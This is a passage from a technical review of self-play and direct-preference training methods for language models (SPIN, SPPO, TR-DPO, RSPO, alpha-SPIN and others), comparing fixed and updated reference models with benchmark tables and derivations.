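The formula also assumes that every possible response appears as a rejected sample, but with ten samples per prompt, almost none do. The loss can then approach its minimum even if the model assigns much of its probability to unsampled responses, as in the toy case from Zeng and colleagues. Drawing new samples in each round helps to find these responses and lower their probability.

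A larger dataset does not by itself avoid the memorisation limit. SPIN's 50,000 prompts also have one response each, so a perfect fit would mean memorising 50,000 texts. In practice, short training and shared weights prevent this, because in a brief run, learning patterns shared by many responses is easier than memorising each one. With seven texts, there are fewer shared patterns to learn and much less to memorise.

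The amount of repetition also differs. Each demonstration served as the preferred response about 14 times over four rounds in SPIN's main experiment, and about 127 times over 40 updates in DITTO's benchmark. DITTO's fixed reference lets the push weaken as the margin grows, but in SPIN the push returns to full strength every round on the same few texts. This may be why SPIN did worse than SFT in the DITTO benchmark, although no experiment has isolated the cause.

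### Results with 50,000 prompts

For their main results, published in 2024, Chen and colleagues started with a version of Mistral 7B that had already undergone SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 dialogues. They ran four rounds of SPIN using 50,000 prompts from the same set, so the model saw no new demonstrations.

The paper calls the target responses human, but OpenAI's Turbo models wrote the dialogues. The experiment therefore tested whether a small model could learn more from a stronger model's answers.

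From the second round on, the training set contained 100,000 pairs, combining the new samples with those from the previous round. Half of the rejected responses therefore came from an earlier checkpoint, much as in DITTO's replay comparisons.

They measured the average score on the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics:

| Model | Average score |
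|---|---|
| After SFT | 58.14 |
| SFT, one more pass over the data | 57.23 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 |
| DPO on about 62,000 pairs | 61.31 |
| SPIN for four rounds, then DPO | 64.05 |

The extra pass of SFT is an important control because it has the same ideal end point as SPIN and also used responses the model had already seen. Only SPIN improved the score, so the benefit must come from the rejected samples and the route that training takes.

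More than three quarters of the total gain came from two tests. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 26.8 to 39.0, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose from 43.7 to 54.9. Scores on two of the other four tests fell slightly.

The DPO model started from the same SFT model and trained on pairs that GPT-4 had judged. SPIN outperformed it in the second round without using those judgments. But by then SPIN had trained on 150,000 pairs and refreshed its rejected responses once, while the DPO model used a fixed dataset. The comparison shows that demonstrations can replace a large set of labelled pairs, but not that SPIN learns more from each pair. Adding DPO at the end improved results further, which suggests that the labels contained information the demonstrations lacked.

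Each new round improved the model less than the last. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was approaching its limit, but their settings would have slowed training in any case. They cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised beta from 0.1 to 5 for the final one. At a beta of 5, a margin of only 0.8 reduces the push to 0.018.

They also continued the first round for several more passes over the same pairs. Most of the improvement came in the first two passes, and further passes did not reach the score of a second round with new samples. A new round changes both the samples and the reference model, so this experiment does not show which one mattered.

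One example gives an idea of what the model learned. When asked how commuters in Southampton travel, the SFT model gave precise percentages that it had probably invented. The target response began with a disclaimer about having no current data. After SPIN, the model gave the same disclaimer and described the options without percentages.

In another example, about economic growth in the town of Horsham, the third-round model's answer also began with a disclaimer that it lacked recent data. It then quoted growth rates to one decimal place from a supposed 2019 report. In this case, the model had learned to imitate the wording of the cautious answer but not to be cautious about the figures it gave.

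To find out how much data SPIN needs, Chen and colleagues ran one pass of the first round on 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 prompts. The average score rose with the number of prompts. They didn't test fewer than 14,000, so their results don't identify a minimum. The smallest run had 2,000 times as many demonstrations as each author supplied for DITTO.

All four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 processors, most of it spent on training. The paper describes the volume of synthetic data as a burden that future work should reduce.

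### A judge instead of demonstrations

SPIN's demonstrations limit how well the model can perform, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In another form of self-play, a judge compares the model's samples, so both the preferred and the rejected response come from the model. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, SPPO, in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*.

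SPPO uses only the probability that the judge prefers one response to another and does not assume that each response has a reward. It can therefore handle preferences that form a cycle, as in the earlier example where each of three answers beat the next by two to one. A policy that always gave one answer would lose two thirds of its comparisons with the answer that beats it, but one that gave each answer a third of the time would win half of its comparisons with any opponent.

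The second policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its policy alone. SPPO tries to approach such an equilibrium by repeatedly increasing the probability of responses that beat the current model's output:

loss = ( log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − (W − 1/2)/β )²

W is the estimated share of comparisons that response y wins against samples from π_t. If beta is 0.1, a response that wins 80% of its comparisons has a target of +3, so its log-probability should rise by 3. One that wins 30% has a target of −2. Each response has its own finite target, whereas DPO and IPO control only the gap between two responses.

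Wu and colleagues trained models with SPPO, using 60,000 prompts without responses and PairRM, a judge with 0.4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a model built on Mistral 7B had a win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, and one built on Llama 3 8B had 38.8%, after correcting for the evaluator's bias toward long answers. Repeated rounds of DPO or IPO with PairRM tended to lower scores on other benchmarks, while SPPO's improvements carried over to them.

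SPPO needs no demonstrations, but it doesn't solve the problem of learning from four emails. PairRM encodes general preferences about good answers, not one particular person's writing style. A preference model for that person's style would itself need examples to learn from.

### When the rejected response is just as good

SPIN marks every sample as worse than the demonstration, even if the sample is equally good. In the ideal case this does no harm, because a good response marked worse as a sample is also marked better elsewhere as a demonstration, and the two effects cancel once the model matches the data. But with one demonstration per prompt, SPIN only ever marks a good alternative as worse. As the model improves, a growing share of its samples may be good alternatives.

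Spreadsheet formulas make the problem easy to measure, because a computer can check whether two formulas give the same result. SUM(A1:A5) and A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 are equivalent, but if the dataset contains only the first, SPIN treats the second as a mistake. In *Formula SPIN*, Xie (2026) found that 15–20% of the formulas a model generated were equivalent but not identical to the target. Since the dataset uses different forms in different examples, the same form could be preferred in one pair and rejected in another.

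Xie's method, FormulaSPIN, runs each generated formula and weights its pair by the result:

| Generated formula | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|
| Gives a different result from the target | 1 |
| Gives the same result in a different form | up to 0.25 |
| Is identical to the target or fails to run | 0 |

The middle weight rises as equivalent formulas become more common relative to wrong ones. On a benchmark of about 70,000 examples, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reproduced the target formula exactly 68.2% of the time after SFT, 70.6% after four rounds of SPIN and 74.9% after four rounds of FormulaSPIN. The share of formulas with the right result was 81.1% after SFT, 82.4% after SPIN and 87.1% after FormulaSPIN.

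Xie attributes part of the gain to the changing weight, but the published shares of equivalent and wrong formulas imply that the weight barely changed, from about 0.13 in the first round to 0.14 in the last. A constant weight of 0.10 gave only 72.3% exact matches, and such a small change in weight does not obviously explain the difference.

Giving equivalent formulas no weight produced the right result 86.9% of the time, almost as often as the full method, but an exact match only 70.1% of the time. The small weight therefore helped mainly with the form of the formula. Form matters much more in personal emails. When two messages make the same request, the one that sounds like the person should still be preferred. Also, no program can run two emails to check whether they are equivalent.

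Other samples are partly right. A draft may contain one bad sentence and several that the person also wrote, but the SPIN loss lowers the probability of the whole draft. If the draft and the person's text begin with the same words, those words have the same probability in both, so the loss's effects on them cancel exactly. After the first difference, a shared sentence follows different text in each response, so its probabilities no longer cancel.

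*DRIFT* (Liao, Song and Lu, AAAI 2026) removes the shared text from the comparison. It finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both responses, even if other tokens come between, and applies the DPO-style loss only to the remaining tokens. It also adds a second loss that encourages the model to give each word of the target a high probability somewhere in its output.

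They trained Qwen2.5 3B on 82,000 summarisation examples and measured ROUGE-1, the overlap between the words of a generated summary and those of the target. The score was 44.0 after SFT. After four rounds, it was 48.7 with DRIFT and 44.9 with SPIN. DRIFT scored 47.3 in the first round. Removing the masking lowered that score by 0.8, and removing the second loss lowered it by 0.3. ROUGE-1 may overstate DRIFT's improvement, because the second loss trains the model to use the target's words, which the metric counts.

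These experiments also tested how well ordinary SPIN holds up over several rounds. Together with a run by Zeng and colleagues, who used the same family of dialogues as the original experiment, they give a less favourable picture than the 2024 results:

| Experiment | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Leaderboard average | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.1 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
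| Zeng and colleagues | MT-Bench | 5.4 | 6.2 | 3.3 | – | – |
| Xie | Exact matches (%) | 68.2 | 68.5 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 70.6 |
| Liao and colleagues | ROUGE-1 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 46.1 | 44.9 |

In all three later experiments, SPIN reached its best score in the first or second round and then declined. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, the model ended well below its starting point. The decline may come from the overshoot that the second theorem predicts for a small beta, or from mislabelled good samples. All three groups used SPIN as a baseline for another method, so they may have tuned it less carefully than its inventors did. Still, a large dataset does not guarantee that more rounds will help. The next section covers alpha-SPIN and RSPO, which try to make SPIN more stable by changing its reference or adding a restraint.

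Using a judge does not remove the labelling problem. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that PairRM often gave one of two responses a very high chance of winning even when they meant almost the same thing. SPPO then trains the model to treat a trivial difference as a large one. They report that standard SPPO's performance can get worse during training, and blame these overconfident labels.

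Their method measures the similarity S of the two responses with a separate model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and moves the win rate towards 50%:

adjusted W = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (W − 1/2)

If the judge gives a response a 95% chance of winning, the adjusted figure is 86% when S is 0.2 but only 54.5% when S is 0.9. This adjustment weakens the training signal for similar pairs, so S-SPPO adds a second term that keeps the model's internal representations of the two responses apart. With Llama 3 8B, S-SPPO reached a win rate of 52.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, or 47.5% after correcting for length. The corrected figure is almost nine points above what Wu and colleagues reported for SPPO with a Llama 3 model of the same size.

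This adjustment could remove the signal that matters for personal style. The similarity model compares meanings, so a stiff email and a chatty one with the same content might count as nearly identical, and the adjusted win rate would be close to 50% even if the person strongly preferred the chatty one. DRIFT's masking would keep that signal, because it discards the words the two emails share and trains on the ones that differ.

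## Should the reference model stay fixed or be updated?

SPIN replaces its reference model after every round, while DITTO keeps the same one throughout. When Shaikh and colleagues updated DITTO's reference model during training, its win rate fell from 70.1% to 45.8%. Yet several groups with much larger datasets have found that updating the reference improves results. The findings may differ partly because of how strongly the reference model constrains the policy, since every update weakens that constraint.

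### Updates act like a smaller beta

Suppose the reward r stays the same and every round of training reaches the best policy exactly. The first round reweights the original reference by the reward:

π_1 ∝ π_ref · exp( r/β )

If π_1 then becomes the reference, the second round applies the same factor again:

π_2 ∝ π_1 · exp( r/β ) ∝ π_ref · exp( 2r/β )

After T rounds, the factor is exp( T · r/β ). A fixed reference with a beta of β/T would give the same policy.

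For example, suppose the reference makes two responses equally likely, their rewards differ by 1, and beta is 1. One round of training gives the better response a probability of 0.73. More rounds leave it at 0.73 if the reference stays fixed, because the best policy hasn't changed, but if the reference is updated after each round, the probability reaches 0.88 after two rounds and 0.98 after four.

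If the reference keeps being updated, the policy eventually puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, therefore treat the choice of reference as a choice between two objectives. Training with a fixed reference maximises reward minus a KL penalty, while training with a moving one maximises reward alone and only limits the size of each step. They expect the penalty to reduce overfitting and forgetting, and expect removing it to improve performance on the task the model is being trained for.

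The same relation holds for IPO on a single pair. With beta at 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5, so four rounds, each with a new reference, give a total margin of 20, the target for a beta of 0.025. The relation is less exact for DPO, whose loss has no minimum when one response always wins, so the result also depends on how long training lasts. It is less exact still for SPIN, because its scoring function changes in each round as the model gets closer to the demonstrations.

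### What an update does to the gradient

In DPO, the weight on a preference pair's gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.018 as the pair's scaled margin grows from 0 to 4. Replacing the reference model with the current policy resets the margin to 0, which returns the weight to 0.5.

In a simple model, each step increases a pair's scaled margin in proportion to the push. In the time a fixed-reference run takes to reach a scaled margin of 4, a run that updates its reference three times, at equal intervals, reaches a total of about 10. This is because most of the fixed-reference run goes into the last small gains, while each update restarts the fast early growth.

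The reference affects only the size of the push. The full gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−β · margin) · gradient of [ log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) ]

The last factor sets the direction and depends only on the policy. When training on a single pair with small steps of plain gradient descent, the policy therefore follows the same path whether the reference is fixed or moving, but at a different speed.

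With many pairs, the reference also determines how much weight each one gets in training. Under a fixed reference, pairs that the policy has already learned have large margins and get little weight, so training concentrates on the others. Updating the reference to the current policy resets all the margins to zero, which returns every pair to a weight of 0.5, including those already learned.

### Resetting as a cure for overoptimization

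Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, argue that this reset can reduce overoptimization. They call their method TR-DPO, after trust-region methods, which optimise a function within a limited range around the current point. It updates the reference in one of two ways:

- A hard update copies the policy into the reference after a set number of steps.
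- A soft update blends the two models' weights at every step: new reference = a · policy + (1 − a) · old reference. The mixing weight a lies between 0 and 1.

Their argument concerns the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. With s = −β · margin, the curvature for one pair is

σ(s) · ∇²s + σ(s) · (1 − σ(s)) · ∇s ∇sᵀ

Here ∇ and ∇² stand for first and second derivatives with respect to the model's weights. Both terms shrink as the margin grows. The coefficient of the second term falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to 0.018 at a scaled margin of 4. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that once both responses in a pair start losing probability, the flat loss makes the decline hard to reverse, and that updating the reference model restores enough curvature for training to leave the flat region.

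This is a hypothesis, and their own IPO results don't fit it easily. They acknowledge that part of IPO's curvature does not shrink during training, yet updating the reference helped IPO at least as much as DPO on most of their tests. The reset also restores the push towards a larger margin, and that push made both responses less likely in the first place.

They tested the idea on the small recurrent network that Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues had used to show probability shifting to unseen sequences. They ran SFT on three of the nine possible sequences, then trained the network for 200 passes on one preference pair. Over 100 runs, ordinary DPO raised the probability of sequences outside the pair. TR-DPO lowered their probability and made the preferred sequence more likely, with either a soft update or a hard update every eight steps.

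With a single preference pair, however, the choice of reference should mainly change the speed of training. TR-DPO may only have moved the model further along the same path that ordinary DPO would have taken with more time or larger steps. The optimiser could make the two paths differ, but a longer run with a fixed reference would be an easy check.

The toy problem also counts training as successful when the preferred sequence becomes more likely. A model that had memorized someone's email would pass the same test. So although the experiment uses as few examples as possible, it can't show whether updating the reference model causes overfitting.

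### How much TR-DPO gained

The main experiments used far more data than any one person could supply:

| Dataset | Preference pairs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH (helpful and harmless dialogue) | 160,800 | Pythia |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries) | 73,396 | Pythia |
| UltraFeedback (general instructions) | 61,135 | Llama 3 8B |

The largest gains came with the base version of Llama 3 after SFT. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, DPO scored 18.2% and TR-DPO with hard updates scored 27.7%, a gain of 9.5 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the largest gain was 5.4 points, from 15.9% to 21.3%. With the chat version of Llama 3, the gains were only about 3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2 on Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from another group's paper, whose setup they had copied.

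They also varied how often the hard update took place. The middle column below follows from the size of the dataset and their batch size of 128:

| Steps between updates | Updates in the run | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 18.2 |
| 256 | 1 | 20.3 |
| 128 | 3 | 21.7 |
| 64 | 7 | 24.3 |
| 32 | 14 | 27.7 |
| 16 | 29 | 26.4 |

Updating more often than every 16 steps made training unstable. The scores rose and then fell, much as they did when Liu and colleagues lowered beta with a fixed reference. We would expect this if updates worked mostly by loosening the restraint on the model.

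The summarisation results are less consistent. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred the hard-update version in 49.4% of 500 comparisons and ordinary DPO in 41.0%, a lead of 8.4 points. The soft-update version lost to ordinary DPO by 7.8 points. With 12 billion parameters, both versions lost narrowly. Each of these differences has a sampling error of about 4 points.

The lead of 8.4 points is also odd. The run updated its reference every 512 steps, but one pass over 73,396 pairs in batches of 128 takes 573 steps. With these settings, the reference changed once, 61 steps before the end, when the learning rate was already low. One late update seems unlikely to produce such a gain, so either the published settings are incomplete or chance accounts for much of the difference.

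The soft update raises a similar doubt. If it ran at every step with a mixing weight of 0.6, the reference would trail the policy by less than one step, and it's hard to see why that would have worked well when frequent hard updates did not. Anyone reproducing the method should check how often the soft update actually runs.

Updating the reference model too often hurt performance even with 160,800 preference pairs. On the dialogue data, the smallest Pythia model lost to ordinary DPO by 51.0% to 29.6% when the reference model got a hard update every 64 steps.

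### Is a lower beta enough?

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether updating the reference model merely has the same effect as lowering beta. They trained the smallest Pythia model on the dialogue data at several values of beta, with and without updates, and plotted response quality against the KL divergence from the original model. GPT-4 scored the responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At low KL, the two methods did equally well. At high KL, ordinary DPO got worse while TR-DPO maintained its quality, and TR-DPO's best score was higher.

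TR-DPO with a beta of 0.03 ended at about the same KL divergence as DPO with a beta of 0.01. This agrees with the algebra, because the published settings imply that the TR-DPO run had two hard updates, and so three rounds, and 0.03 divided by 3 is 0.01. The match may be partly luck, since the last round was shorter than the others and DPO doesn't train to its optimum.

TR-DPO still produced better responses at that distance, and both the preferred and rejected texts in the data kept higher probabilities. According to the algebra, the policies should be identical, so the difference must come from the course of training. One possible reason is that an update changes the relative influence of the pairs, which a lower beta doesn't do in the same way. This experiment is the best evidence that updating can do more than loosen the restraint, although it used one model from 2023 and an automatic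 judge.

### Mathematics with new samples in every round

Xiong and colleagues compared a fixed and an updated reference more directly. They trained Gemma 1.1 7B to solve mathematics problems over several turns using a Python interpreter. Their version of DPO compares whole solutions but counts only the tokens the model wrote, because the model does not control the interpreter's replies.

In each of three rounds, they sampled 30 solutions per problem, checked the final answers, and paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. This gave 15,000 to 20,000 new pairs per round. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set that includes algebra, geometry and number theory:

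| Reference | Beta | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | – | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Fixed | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Updated every round | 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| Updated every round | 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Updated every round | 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |

At a beta of 0.1, updating the reference model gained 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH over keeping it fixed. The fixed reference was tested at only one beta, so a smaller value might have closed some of the gap.

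The last row makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Three rounds with a beta of 0.5 correspond algebraically to a fixed reference with a beta of about 0.17. That restrains the model more than the fixed run's beta of 0.1, yet the updated model still did better on both tests. The algebra is only a rough guide, since neither run trained to its optimum.

The run with the fixed reference also ended with lower scores than one round of training can reach. The first-round model from the updated run scored 81.5 on GSM8K and 49.1 on MATH, and both runs use the SFT model as the reference in that round. Keeping the model too close to the reference could explain why later rounds didn't improve it, but not why it got worse.

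Xiong and colleagues suspect that updating the reference model helped because checking an answer gives a more accurate reward than judging a chat response. They add that correct solutions make up a small part of all possible texts, so losing variety does little harm. Neither point holds for personal emails, because nobody can check an email's style against an answer key and a person may want to write many different emails.

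### When errors enter the reference

A fixed reference also helps to correct mistakes. Suppose a mislabelled pair has trained the policy to favour the worse of two emails, with a scaled margin of 2 in the wrong direction. If the same emails come up later with the right label, the margin is −2 and the push is 0.88. If the policy has become the reference by then, the push is only 0.5, because the new reference already includes the mistake and the margin is therefore 0.

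Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested how label errors affect training with a moving reference. They trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on 12,000 prompts from the helpful part of the Anthropic dialogue data. After each round, the policy wrote new responses, a reward model chose the better ones, and the experimenters swapped a set share of the labels at random. The previous round's policy served as the reference. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won against the SFT model:

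| Swapped labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

With clean labels, every round helped. With one label in ten wrong, the third round undid part of the gain.

Fu and Xue propose building the next reference from a weighted average of all the policies so far. They learn the weights from the preference data, with an extra term that keeps one policy from taking all the weight. At 10% noise, the third round then reached 68.4% instead of 59.7%. The averaged reference also helped with clean labels, where the third round reached 70.8% instead of 63.9%. They didn't run several rounds with the original reference, so it's unclear whether a fixed reference would have done as well.

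### Keeping a tie to the starting model

SPPO, discussed in the previous section, improved over three rounds with a moving reference and a judge. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, ran it for longer and found that its score peaked in the third round and had dropped by the fifth. Continuing to nine rounds didn't produce a better model. They think the cause is the judge, a small model that may be inaccurate on responses unlike those of the starting model. SPPO limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total.

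Their remedy, RSPO, adds one term to the SPPO loss:

loss = SPPO loss + λ · distance from the starting model

The previous round's model remains the moving reference, and the starting model becomes a second, fixed one. For a fixed reward, this removes the problem of the shrinking beta. Once the policy stops changing, its distance from the previous round's model is zero, so only the penalty for moving away from the starting model, weighted by λ, restrains it. The final policy is therefore the same as with the starting model as the only reference and a beta of λ, regardless of the number of rounds.

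On AlpacaEval 2, with a model built on Mistral 7B and the length correction, the scores were:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated DPO | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| SPPO | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| RSPO | 23.2 | 27.9 | 35.4 |

The penalty slightly hurt results in the first round but improved them by the third. For Mistral, the best penalty combined the KL divergence in both directions. Using only the usual direction, from the policy to the starting model, reached 34.2%. The responses also became more varied from round to round, while SPPO's became slightly less varied.

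The gains were smaller with other models, at about 5 points for Llama 3 8B and 1 point for Gemma 2 2B. Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the penalty but ran SPPO with its default settings, which may exaggerate their method's advantage. The results still show that a moving reference and a fixed anchor can work together.

Image generators provide a more extreme case. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied TR-DPO's hard update to Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, using about 900,000 human-ranked pairs of images. When they updated the reference frequently, the model lost its ability to produce plausible images. They suggest that staying close to the reference no longer protects the policy once the reference begins to degenerate.

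They considered a second penalty on the policy, as in RSPO, but expected it to hold back useful changes. Instead, they measure how far the reference has moved from the original model and freeze it once it passes a threshold. The policy can keep moving, but always relative to a reference that still works. The table shows how often each version beat the original model, averaged over five automatic scores:

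| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 69.4 |
| Fixed reference, beta cut to a fifth | 69.5 |
| Reference reset to the original past a threshold | 69.6 |
| Reference updated, then frozen past a threshold | 76.8 |

Lowering beta hardly helped, so here too the benefit of updating the reference model came from more than a looser restraint. Image generators train differently from language models, and automatic scores are a weak substitute for people's judgments, but the experiment does show that a large dataset doesn't make it safe to update the reference model without restraint.

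### alpha-SPIN: a reference between old and new

Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, applied a similar idea to SPIN. Their method, alpha-SPIN, divides the KL penalty between the previous round's model, π_prev, and the base model, π_base:

a · KL(π ‖ π_prev) + (1 − a) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The paper writes the mixing weight a as alpha, which gives the method its name. Each KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses, so the two terms combine into the average of

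log π − a · log π_prev − (1 − a) · log π_base = log( π / [ π_prev^a · π_base^(1−a) ] )

The expression in square brackets is a geometric mixture of the two models. Normalizing it over all responses gives a probability distribution, π_mix, and changes the total penalty only by a constant for each prompt. The two penalties are therefore equivalent to a single KL penalty with π_mix as the reference.

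The constant cancels in the DPO loss, where the margin becomes a weighted average:

margin = a · (margin relative to π_prev) + (1 − a) · (margin relative to π_base)

This makes the reset partial. Suppose a pair has a scaled margin of 4 relative to the base model when a new round begins. Its margin relative to the previous model is zero. With a at 0.95, the combined scaled margin is 0.2 and the push returns to 0.45. With a at 0.5, the combined margin is 2 and the push is 0.12. Setting a to 1 gives ordinary SPIN.

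For a fixed reward, the mixture also limits how much repeated updates can weaken the restraint. The beta of the equivalent fixed reference can't fall below (1 − a) · β, which is a twentieth of the original when a is 0.95. This limit makes little difference over a short run, since three rounds divide beta by 2.85 with alpha-SPIN and by 3 with ordinary SPIN.

Alami and colleagues also varied which past models supply the rejected responses. SPIN usually mixes responses from the two most recent models. They compared this with using only the latest model and with using every model so far in equal shares. The last option is fictitious play, an idea from game theory in which each player responds to the opponent's average past behaviour.

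They trained Gemma 2B with LoRA on dialogues from UltraChat200k, using 50,000 prompts in the first round and 100,000 in each later one. They report results only for a mixing weight of 0.95, because below 0.8 the model stayed too close to the base to improve much. The average leaderboard scores for alpha-SPIN were:

| Source of rejected responses | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
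| Two latest models | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

Sampling from two models added about one point by the third round, and about half of that came from GSM8K. Replay pairs in DITTO gave a similar but much larger benefit.

The evidence for the mixed reference itself is weaker. On MT-Bench, alpha-SPIN appeared to beat ordinary SPIN in the humanities and science categories and to do about equally well in mathematics and coding, but the paper shows this comparison only in charts. Fictitious play brought slight improvements in some categories. The two references differ so little over three rounds that a large effect would have been surprising, and a longer run would test the method better.

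### Why did updating help TR-DPO and hurt DITTO?

These experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Data | New samples during training? | Effect of updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | 61,135 to 160,800 pairs | No | Usually better, worse if too frequent |
| Xiong and colleagues | 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round | Yes | Better |
| Kang and colleagues | about 900,000 pairs | No | Better if restrained, harmful if frequent and unrestrained |
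| Shaikh and colleagues | 7 demonstrations per author | Yes | Much worse |

No experiment in the table varied only the amount of data, so every explanation of the conflict is an inference.

The simplest explanation is that the moving version of DITTO used the wrong beta, which Shaikh and colleagues may not have tuned separately for it. DITTO's beta is 0.05, and four rounds with a moving reference would be equivalent to using a fixed reference with a beta of about 0.0125. A beta of 0.01 worked well for Liu and colleagues on a Mistral model, but they had about 64,000 pairs, and seven demonstrations may need a much higher beta. A poorly chosen beta can't explain why updating helped in the mathematics and image experiments, which both suggest a benefit beyond that of a lower beta.

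Label noise is a less convincing explanation for the drop. Fu and Xue show that a modest share of wrong labels can cause a decline when the reference moves. But inter-model pairs, the least reliable in DITTO, make up only a tenth of each batch, and the demonstration in the other pairs is usually the better response. TR-DPO also improved on ordinary DPO with labels from human annotators, who make mistakes too. DITTO would have to be unusually sensitive to noise for wrong labels to account for most of the drop.

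New samples can't be the reason on their own either, because Xiong and colleagues sampled in every round and still found that updating helped. But the effect of new samples may depend on the reference. Suppose that during training the log-probability of a demonstration has risen by 30, that of an ordinary sample hasn't changed, and that of a sample with a new bad habit, such as mentioning *Tenet* in every email, has risen by 20. With a fixed reference and a beta of 0.05, the push is 0.18 against the ordinary sample and 0.38 against the sample with the bad habit. Just after the reference is updated, both pushes are 0.5. A fixed reference therefore makes DITTO push hardest against habits that have appeared during training.

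The most likely main cause seems to be the amount of data, and especially how often it repeats. TR-DPO made a single pass over its data, so the pairs that followed an update were new to the policy, and it could learn from full-strength pushes on them. In DITTO, each demonstration is the preferred text roughly 32 times between updates. After each update, the push returns to 0.5 on the same seven texts, which the policy has already fitted. With a fixed reference, the falling push acts as a form of early stopping, and with so few examples, little else stops the policy from memorising them.

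This explanation fits less well with the image experiment, where the reference degenerated despite a huge dataset. Frequent updates may be harmful with any amount of data, and with a small dataset, fewer updates may be enough to cause harm. For someone with seven demonstrations, a fixed reference is the safer choice.

An experiment on the DITTO benchmark could separate the explanations. It would start from the fixed and moving versions and change one thing at a time:

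| Explanation | Change | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned beta | Raise beta to 0.2 in the moving version | The moving version catches up |
| Label noise | Remove the inter-model pairs from both | The gap shrinks |
| New samples | Draw all rejected responses at the start in both | The gap shrinks |
| Repetition | Use about 900 texts by one author, so each wins only once | The gap shrinks or reverses |

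The first three changes would be quick to test, since training each version with ten authors would take about two and a half hours. Testing the fourth requires prolific writers, and the number of training steps would have to stay at 40 so that only the repetition changes. All the comparisons should include checkpoints at the same KL divergence from the original model, because updating the reference lets the policy move further from that model in the same number of steps.

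## Which models' outputs should be compared?

Choosing a reference model doesn't settle which responses to compare, as a theorem by Pan and colleagues makes clear. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, p⁺ and p⁻. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · ( p⁺(y | x) / p⁻(y | x) )^(1/β)

This is the formula from the section on self-play, except that the responses can now come from any source. The logarithm of the ratio acts as the reward, so a habit is rewarded if it is more common in the preferred texts than in the rejected ones.

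For example, suppose a person uses a stock opening in 1% of their emails and mentions *Tenet* in 2%. The initial model's figures are 50% and 0.1%. The current policy has lost the stock opening but overfitted to the film, so its figures are 2% and 20%. With the person's emails as the preferred responses, the rewards are:

| Source of rejected responses | Stock opening | Mention of *Tenet* |
|---|---|---|
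| Initial model | −3.9 | +3.0 |
| Current policy | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Equal mix of both | −3.3 | −1.6 |

Samples from the initial model would encourage the policy to mention *Tenet* even more. Samples from the current policy correct that habit but do little to stop the stock opening from returning. Using a mix discourages both the overuse of *Tenet* and the stock opening, which is a good argument for DITTO's replay pairs.

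### What do fresh samples add to SFT?

Pan and colleagues also study the case where the preferred responses stay fixed and the rejected ones always come from the current policy, much like DITTO's online pairs. They prove that DPO then does almost the same thing as SFT.

When the scaled margin is small, the push is close to 0.5 for every pair. The rejected responses then contribute the average of ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) over the policy's own samples, multiplied by a constant. This average is exactly zero, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to 1. Only the SFT gradient on the preferred responses remains. The push does vary slightly with the margin, and this adds a KL penalty, so DPO approximately minimises

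(β/2) · [ SFT loss + (β/2) · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

With about 42,000 prompts, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO with fresh samples and 35.8 after SFT on the same preferred responses. With 4,603 prompts, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7.

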